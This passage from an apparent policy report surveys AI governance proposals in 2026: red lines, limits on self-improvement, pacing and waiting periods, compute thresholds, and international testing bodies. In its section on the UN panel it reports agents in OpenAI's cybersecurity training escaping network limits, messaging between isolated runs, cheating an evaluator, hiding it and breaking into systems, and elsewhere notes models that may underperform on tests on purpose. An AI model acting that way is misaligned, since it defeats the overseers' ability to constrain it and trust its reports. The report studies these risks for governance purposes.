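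The military case is harder for anyone who equates control with approving each action. A missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a ship, at 900 metres per second, arrives in about 22 seconds. If ten come at once, an officer has about two seconds for each. The officer can still decide when to switch on an automated defence system, in what area and against what kinds of target, and a legislature can decide whether the navy should have it at all. People then exercise control earlier, when they have time to think but don't know exactly what will happen. Predicting what the system will do therefore matters more than being able to switch it off, since switching it off under attack would leave the ship undefended.

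Many people would accept AI weapons that fire without human approval for shooting down missiles, but not for killing people. According to CoinGeek, the organisers of a campaign for AI red lines give two examples of what to prohibit: weapons that kill a human "without meaningful human control and accountability", and giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The word "meaningful" doesn't specify how much control is enough. An officer who approves fifty targets in an hour has some control over each strike, but perhaps not much.

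It is also unclear how far the September call applies to weapons. It addresses frontier models and doesn't exempt armed forces, but it has no military provisions. The gap matters because militaries are integrating commercial AI systems into weapons prematurely, as The Elders, a group of former leaders, warn. Diplomats have mostly dealt with autonomous weapons separately. At a New York forum that month, which Aguirre's institute co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials called on states to start negotiating a binding instrument on these weapons.

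In the third case, the model obeys its one master in everything, so control has completely succeeded in the technical senses of the word. But if the master is a government that wants to find and silence its critics, better control makes the model more dangerous to them, because an unreliable model might have failed at the task. A company with the same control could use the model to outmanoeuvre regulators or competitors.

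Remedies for this case can work against each other. Giving a government power over the company's model limits the company's power but increases the government's. Releasing the model openly prevents any single party from controlling it, but then nobody can switch off all the copies. Splitting control between several bodies, for example by requiring a court or a foreign evaluator to agree to certain uses, avoids both problems but slows decisions in an emergency. The September text has no provision on this beyond its references to international law and to sharing the benefits.

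Countries without frontier AI developers have little say over advanced AI, even when it is under human control and nobody behaves badly. For example, a Californian company could control its model perfectly while Kenyans have little influence over it.

### Does agreeing on the word help?

A sceptic can argue from these cases that a measure that serves one meaning of control can do nothing for another, or even undermine it. On this view, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much the signatories agree, and the dispute returns once somebody has to write a test or a law.

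The list of signatories supports this. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies in which voters do not choose the government. Their foreign ministers could sign a text about human control, but would have had trouble signing one that required control by elected institutions. The vagueness also causes a problem after signing, because a government could cite a shutdown rule as proof that it had met the goal while its companies trained models whose behavior nobody could predict.

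Defenders of the text can reply that diplomats often start with a phrase everyone can accept, and that governments would never begin to talk if they had to settle the meaning first. The best evidence for this came seven weeks later, when six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, agreed on a further declaration at a meeting on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, although France had been missing from the September list. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and it lists the September call among the efforts that laid the groundwork. Norway will also make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's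 *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

This shows that a vague goal does not have to prevent more specific talks, but it does not show that the goal led to them. The Paris text also credits four other efforts, including a UN Security Council meeting two days after the September launch, and that summer's break-in at Hugging Face might have brought the same people together anyway. Fewer countries signed the more specific text. There were only six, five of them from the September list, although fewer governments may have taken part. The United States sent its treasury secretary to the discussions but did not sign. China, Google and Meta have not signed either, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

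The reply that tentative wording is only a starting point also gets weaker with time. Governments first signed a statement of concern about control in 2023, and three years later the leaders most concerned about it were still asking UN members only to "explore" an institution.

Progress has been greatest on the ability to stop AI systems, the meaning of "control" that divides governments least. The companies in Paris promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The shutdown promise also needs more work, because Mistral, which publishes open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them, cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers.

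## Red lines, slower development and conditional halts

A company can keep its AI under human control and still build something other people don't want built. Several groups have therefore proposed goals that restrict development itself. The narrowest would prohibit a short list of uses and behaviours, and the broadest would stop all work towards superintelligence. Proposals between these would slow AI research, and some of them come from people who run the leading companies.

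### Red lines

On 22 September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The non-profits CeSIA and The Future Society manage the campaign. By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Over 90 organisations had also signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

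The organisers endorse no particular red lines and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples of two kinds. Red lines on use bind whoever operates a system. Besides the nuclear and autonomous weapons mentioned earlier, these include mass surveillance, systems that pass for human without disclosing that they are AI, and superhuman persuasion aimed at large populations. Red lines on behaviour mostly bind the developer, because they concern what a system can do. They would prohibit deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

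Some of these red lines are much easier to write into law than others. A rule that companies must tell users they are talking to a machine is simple, because it is clear whether a company has done so. Another proposed red line would prohibit any system that people can't immediately shut down once they have lost meaningful control of it. Read literally, this would rule out most open models, such as the kind Z.ai publishes, because nobody can recall the copies.

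### What governments have agreed by the deadline

As 2026 ends, governments have not reached the agreement that the campaign asked for. The organisers had suggested that states endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February and define a fuller set at the UN's talks in Geneva in July. They proposed that by December either the General Assembly take up a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing ministers launch them. In late September, CeSIA and The Future Society were still asking governments to open negotiations. The Paris declaration of November did not set shared limits on risk.

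Some partial red lines exist, most of them older than the campaign. The organisers point to a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and to a 2021 UNESCO recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, which 193 states adopted. Neither is legally binding. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, but only within the EU. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and each company chooses its own.

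The campaign also held six workshops in five countries, and reports that participants at every one named the same six dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is encouraging, but people at a workshop on red lines probably favour having some. It is also easier to agree that biological weapons are unacceptable than to agree how much help from a chatbot crosses the line, and fifteen months was a short time to settle the second question by treaty.

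### Limits on recursive self-improvement

A year after the launch, the same two organisations joined AI Safety Connect, which convenes meetings on AI safety, in its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September. They urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". They argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed.

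AI companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on self-improvement. The signatories want governments to use these limits as the starting point for a common threshold that independent experts verify. An authority with legal powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements. This would include systems used only inside a company, which the leaders' September call did not clearly cover.

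The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, had asked for such limits ten days earlier. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) supported him on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and added that countries should invest in hardware to verify a future deal between the United States and China.

The hard part is deciding what to limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that companies have used AI models for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. Few people want to prohibit the first, and Amodei agrees that the second would be dangerous, so the threshold has to go somewhere between them. The signatories leave governments to decide where.

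### Slower development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. According to Clark, the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, since competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It does not ask for the slowdown itself. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one reader's explanation that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn it off.

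In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

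Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for frontier developers. Its most concrete restriction would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Regulating when a company may start using a new model in its research partly avoids the problem of defining self-improvement, because the law would not have to classify every kind of automation as safe or unsafe. Someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

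Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it.

Pachocki wants several companies to accept the same limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he proposed a shared measure of progress based on how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to the word fragment that actually comes next, and the score, called the loss, is an average over many steps:

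loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct next fragment)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures carry the same information, and lower is better for both. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it excludes from their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37 per cent. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 per cent.

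Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits on this scale and would not cross the first until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Unlike a waiting period, this limit would not expire, so the companies would have to stay below it if research on monitoring made no progress.

### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

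The figure comes from the group's computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The forecasters postponed the pretraining run in the model but let all other research and development continue. A company's staff and existing AI models could therefore keep improving their methods during the six weeks, which presumably explains why the company makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the computer model slightly underestimates the delay.

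The forecasters used the same model for the waiting periods. They generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
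|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | – |

A wait applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. Gould and Bostock explain that it isn't much longer, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

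All these numbers depend on one model and are the middle of wide ranges. The 2-to-3-day estimate is probably the most sensitive to its assumptions, since the delay would be closer to six weeks if progress depended mostly on large pretraining runs. Pachocki expects breakthroughs could come within months, particularly in pretraining, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). Even six weeks would be far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

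Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 km/h but needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

### Conditional halts and bans

A conditional halt stops development when something specific happens, or until something specific has been achieved. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty of the first type. The treaty would set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, above which auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

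The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* summarises these as broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public support. The conditional treaty lets a developer continue unless the institutes find a reason to stop it, so when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, the treaty would allow work that this ban would prohibit.

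A ban on superintelligence is difficult to apply because nobody can be sure in advance which training run would produce it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, propose limiting the computation used in training instead. Under their draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

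More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who is bound | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A use or behaviour on an agreed list | Don't build it, release it or use it, depending on the line | States, then companies and users through national law | Agreement by the end of 2026 |
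| Statement on RSI | A common threshold for self-improvement, still to be set | Limit self-improvement until it is safe | Frontier developers, through their governments | No date, but negotiations should open "now" |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | None | Support work on tools for pacing | The US government | No date |
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models | Frontier developers | No date |
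| Pachocki's common limits | An agreed loss | Stop there until monitoring reaches a milestone | Developers that agree | No date |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A compute threshold | Undergo audits, and pause if the risks are unacceptable | Developers, through states that join | No date |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Work towards superintelligence | Stop until there is scientific consensus and public support | Nobody by name | No date |
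| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or banned research | Stop until development can proceed safely | States that join, led by the US and China | No date |

Only the Global Call has a deadline, and governments are about to miss it. The other proposals can't fail this way, but they also give their supporters no set date on which to ask governments what they have done.

### Can anyone define the threshold?

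Computing power is the easiest thing to measure. Training a large model takes many specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a possible systemic risk, and an executive order by US President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

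Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds, but they differ widely. In those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation begins at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 10²⁴ in a little over three years and fall below a threshold of 10²⁵. Some researchers would revise the number every couple of months, much more often than states usually amend a treaty.

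Testing what a model can do is closer to the real concern but less reliable. Small changes to a test's wording can change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability beforehand. The researcher Luca Righetti, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer questions about biology and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with AI help, and designing practical tests from there. However, failing a test has become weaker evidence of safety, because models increasingly recognise tests and might do badly on purpose.

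Perplexity is a better measure than computing power in one respect, because it captures progress from better methods as well as from more chips. A commenter at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a reaction collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Pachocki also considers perplexity harder to game than ordinary benchmarks.

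Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with two objections, The Rupture Brief reported. The first is that each company measures the loss on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable. An outside body could perhaps fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The second objection, that a limit on the loss alone ignores improvements made after pretraining, is harder to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference arose after pretraining, largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. Such a limit would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic prefers to track several measures at once.

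States could probably agree on a threshold for identifying models that need closer examination. A threshold that stops projects automatically is much harder to justify. The conditional treaty therefore uses its threshold to trigger an audit, after which people decide whether to pause. The MIRI draft has no such review for large training runs, so it would stop some harmless projects. Its supporters accept this because they think allowing even one dangerous project could be fatal.

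### Does delay buy safety?

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when a widely discussed open letter called for one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for misbehaviour was like doing human psychology experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now see many ways AI can go wrong by studying current models. Amodei argues that they could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels.

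This is a good argument for learning as much as possible from present models, but the lessons may not carry over to later ones. If the models of 2028 differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023, researchers may find they spent the extra time studying the wrong thing and have to ask for another delay.

Lifland and colleagues think many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. They don't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. If they are right, the waiting periods add very little safety.

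A delay could also help even without a scientific breakthrough, because governments could use it to train inspectors, set up incident reporting and practise shutting systems down. But four months is a short time for a parliament to pass a law, let alone for states to ratify a treaty. The delay may also help less if it stops training but lets companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, since they may then advance very quickly once it ends.

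### Does a halt favour whoever ignores it?

Fauchet (2026) objects in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that voluntary limits reward whoever breaks them. The same is true between countries. Pachocki agrees that a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to those that don't. Amodei argues against any pause on the grounds that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

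The leading companies have nevertheless slowed down a little voluntarily. Anthropic's delay is one example. OpenAI's leaders also wrote in November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They named no outsider who could confirm this. These examples suggest that a company can withstand a pause of some weeks, but they provide little evidence about a halt of several years.

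Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a longer halt would need more than one country. Anthropic concluded earlier in 2026 that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. They disagree about the order of events. Amodei wants democratic countries to slow down as far as their lead allows while they seek coordination with China. Lifland thinks the American lead is much too short for this to make the risk very small. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without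 losing.

Lifland's plan limits the loss if talks fail, because the pause can end when they do. It still requires the American government to recognize in time that China will not agree. Amodei's plan avoids this risk but gains only as much time as the lead allows.

Supporters of red lines cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which smaller states and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. The treaty could still do good because a country that gives up its own mines protects its own people. A ban on dangerous AI among countries that don't build any would protect them much less. It might create a norm that others later adopt, but the risk from countries outside the ban would remain. A halt that includes every leading developer would remove most of the advantage of racing, provided that each could check on the others and had reason to stay in.

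### Leading firms and lost benefits

Many people distrust limits that the leading companies have proposed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning that race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market flotation. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's earlier call for a global slowdown was genuine.

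Amodei replies that Anthropic has acted first, by admitting evaluators and delaying its own model, and that the law should bind every frontier company. Such a law would meet Karpf's demand for penalties if it included them, but whether it would entrench the leading companies depends on the type of limit. Licences and audits favour large companies because they cost small ones roughly as much. A ceiling on capability favours the leader's rivals, because it stops the leader first and lets them catch up. Pachocki's proposal would therefore be an odd way to protect OpenAI's lead, unless the companies set the ceiling just above their own best models, which is a good reason for somebody else to set it.

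The other common objection is that slower progress would delay life-saving treatments. Amodei, who opposes a pause but supports pacing, feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each month of delay would mean deaths that earlier cures could have prevented.

Supporters of a ban reply that people could keep the AI they already have, and that many medical uses don't need superintelligence. But the discoveries Amodei hopes for may need models much better than today's, and the MIRI draft would prohibit those models. The case for a ban therefore also depends on comparing risks, because a delay postpones the benefits, whereas an irreversible loss of control would end them. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how likely that loss is and how much each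 extra year reduces the risk. The two sides disagree about both.

The objection is much weaker against the measures Anthropic has adopted. If its six-week delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it probably holds back cures by about the same amount.

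## Common science, testing and incident reporting

How likely a loss of control is, and how much an extra year would improve safety, are partly questions of fact, so people who disagree about halting AI development can still agree to look for the answers together. Under several proposed goals, states would do this before settling any rules, by assessing the risks jointly, testing models in comparable ways, sharing a research agenda and telling each other promptly about serious incidents. A government would give up less by adopting these goals than by accepting a ban, and institutions or regular meetings already support the first three.

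### Two assessments of the same risks

Governments now have two international scientific assessments of AI. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned. Yoshua Bengio has led it from the start. Governments and international organisations nominate advisers, but Bengio and the writers decide what it contains. The United States withheld its support from the second edition, published in February 2026.

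The newer assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. UN staff support the work, but the UN doesn't review or approve the findings.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
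| What does it cover? | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI |
| What may it recommend? | No specific policies | Nothing prescriptive, though its reports should be relevant to policy |
| Latest output | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026; brief on loss of control, September 2026 |

Neither assessment tells governments what to do, and with good reason. If a panel recommended licences for AI developers, every government opposed to licences would have a motive to reject its science too. The rule applies only to the panel's reports, so its members can still advocate policies elsewhere. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who announced the call for red lines in 2025. Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI in September 2026, as Stanciuc reported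 in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). A government that dislikes the panel's findings can cite either co-chair's advocacy as a reason to reject them.

Two days before that meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes what agents did during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July. Nobody directed the individual steps. The agents got past limits on their network access and passed messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They also cheated one evaluator, attempted to cover this up, and broke into some systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself.

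In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel worries most about how companies now train agents, because this training can give the agents aims that nobody intended and leave them willing to break safety rules they understand and hide that they did. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it warned that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones.

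The panel's brief also defines loss of control differently from the older International AI Safety Report. The brief uses the term for situations in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", while the report reserves it for systems with no clear path back to human control. The case of OpenAI's agents clearly doesn't meet the report's definition, because people did stop them, but it arguably meets the brief's, because nobody reliably constrained them for weeks. A government relying on the report could therefore conclude that loss of control has never happened, while one relying on the brief could conclude that it happened in July.

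Bengio also leads one of the two bodies and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outlet's investigation, and it doesn't show that the account of the break-in is wrong, since that account rests on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by the evaluator METR. However, the panel's main asset is trust, so it needs to publish its members' interests before the press reports them.

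### What came out of Geneva

The General Assembly created the panel together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments could discuss the panel's findings. The forum first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes it as the first forum on AI governance open to all states under a General Assembly mandate. The scholars count more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. By either count, most of the world's governments attended, including many that had not taken part in any earlier AI initiative.

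Discussion followed four themes, each led jointly by a state and a non-governmental representative, according to the United Nations. They were AI's opportunities and wider effects, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The result was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, which appeared on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

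- AI holds great promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

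None of these is a safety test or a limit on what anyone may build, and none has a date. The third may also overstate how much states agree, since co-chairs can report convergence in a summary without asking each state whether it agrees. EJIL: Talk! found that neither Japan's statement nor that of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, mentioned human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law.

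This is partly due to the forum's openness. Joris de Mooij points out in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that including everyone gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. The next co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priority areas when the Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

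The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva session, so delegations had less than a week to check its findings with their own experts. Its central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the session's safety theme with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. In their article *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks with no structured way to talk. They want a formal channel for the panel's evidence before May, and a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate panel, so that poorer countries can take part.

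### Testing models the same way

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want developers to release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. Evaluators in different countries would then need to get comparable results, which is the main purpose of the network of AI safety institutes.

Ten institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common best practices for testing, shared ways to interpret the results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.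 The statement qualifies each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members can choose not to share results.

In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name fits the work, which has always been more about measuring AI than deciding what is safe enough.

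The institutes have learned mostly about testing methods from the network's joint tests. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and found that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results. A second exercise tested two open models in ten languages. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and AI graders did not always agree with human graders. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The testers focused on problems of method and did not try to establish which models were dangerous.

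### One model, two institutes

Two competent institutes can reach very different conclusions about the same model. In an invented example, both test it on the same 100 tasks, each of which involves breaking into a practice computer system. Both use a pass mark, and a model passes if it solves few enough tasks.

Institute A gives the model each task as a plain request, with no tools and only one attempt. The model refuses 40 of the 100 tasks and solves 12 of the other 60. Institute A passes any model that solves fewer than 25 tasks, so this one passes.

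Institute B tells the model in its prompt that the exercise is authorised, so the model refuses none of the tasks. It also gives the model hacking tools and three attempts at each task. The model solves 78 tasks. B passes models that solve fewer than 50, so this one fails.

Changing one thing at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | A's pass mark (fewer than 25) | B's pass mark (fewer than 50) |
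|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no tools, one attempt | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| Prompt that explains the exercise | 20 | Pass | Pass |
| The same prompt, with tools | 40 | Fail | Pass |
| The same prompt and tools, three attempts | 78 | Fail | Fail |

A model that solves a task 40 per cent of the time has a 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, chance of failing three times in a row, so it has about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. This assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help somewhat less. In the third row, the institutes would disagree even if they had run the same test.

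Chance adds to the problem. For a score of 20 out of 100, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28 per cent. A's pass mark of 25 lies within that range. With 400 tasks the standard error would halve, but writing that many realistic tasks would take far more work.

Institute A measured roughly what an ordinary user could get from the model, and Institute B measured what a determined attacker could get. Both results are worth knowing, and neither institute made a mistake. But a minister who hears only "passed" from one country and "failed" from another will probably conclude that someone is incompetent or biased.

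It would be better for the institutes to share the details of their tests than to agree on one protocol, because the easiest protocol to agree on would be A's, which misses the most danger. Each would report its prompts, tools, number of attempts and refusals along with the score, so that the other could rerun the test. They would have to do this in confidence, because a developer that saw the tasks could train its next model on them.

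Safety thresholds are harder to agree on, because how much danger to accept is a political question. Participants at a February 2026 meeting saw the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap, according to the *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation had proposed that the UN panel and regulators write a common evaluation framework, including the thresholds at which companies must disclose information. The panel could help with the methods, but its non-prescriptive mandate would make it poorly suited to setting the thresholds, so governments would have to set them.

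### Research that rivals can share

Some of the methods don't exist yet, so another goal is to agree on what researchers should work on. The best-known attempt is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 researchers from universities and AI companies in China, the United States and elsewhere. The first edition divides the work into three parts: assessing a system's risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them after deployment through monitoring and intervention. There is also a 2026 edition.

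The researchers looked for subjects on which even competitors benefit from sharing results. Rival aircraft makers share safety information because a crash discourages people from flying in any maker's planes. An AI company might similarly share a better way to detect deception in a model, though it would hesitate if the work also made its rivals' models more useful. The agenda lists priorities but has no budget, so what it achieves depends on who pays for the research.

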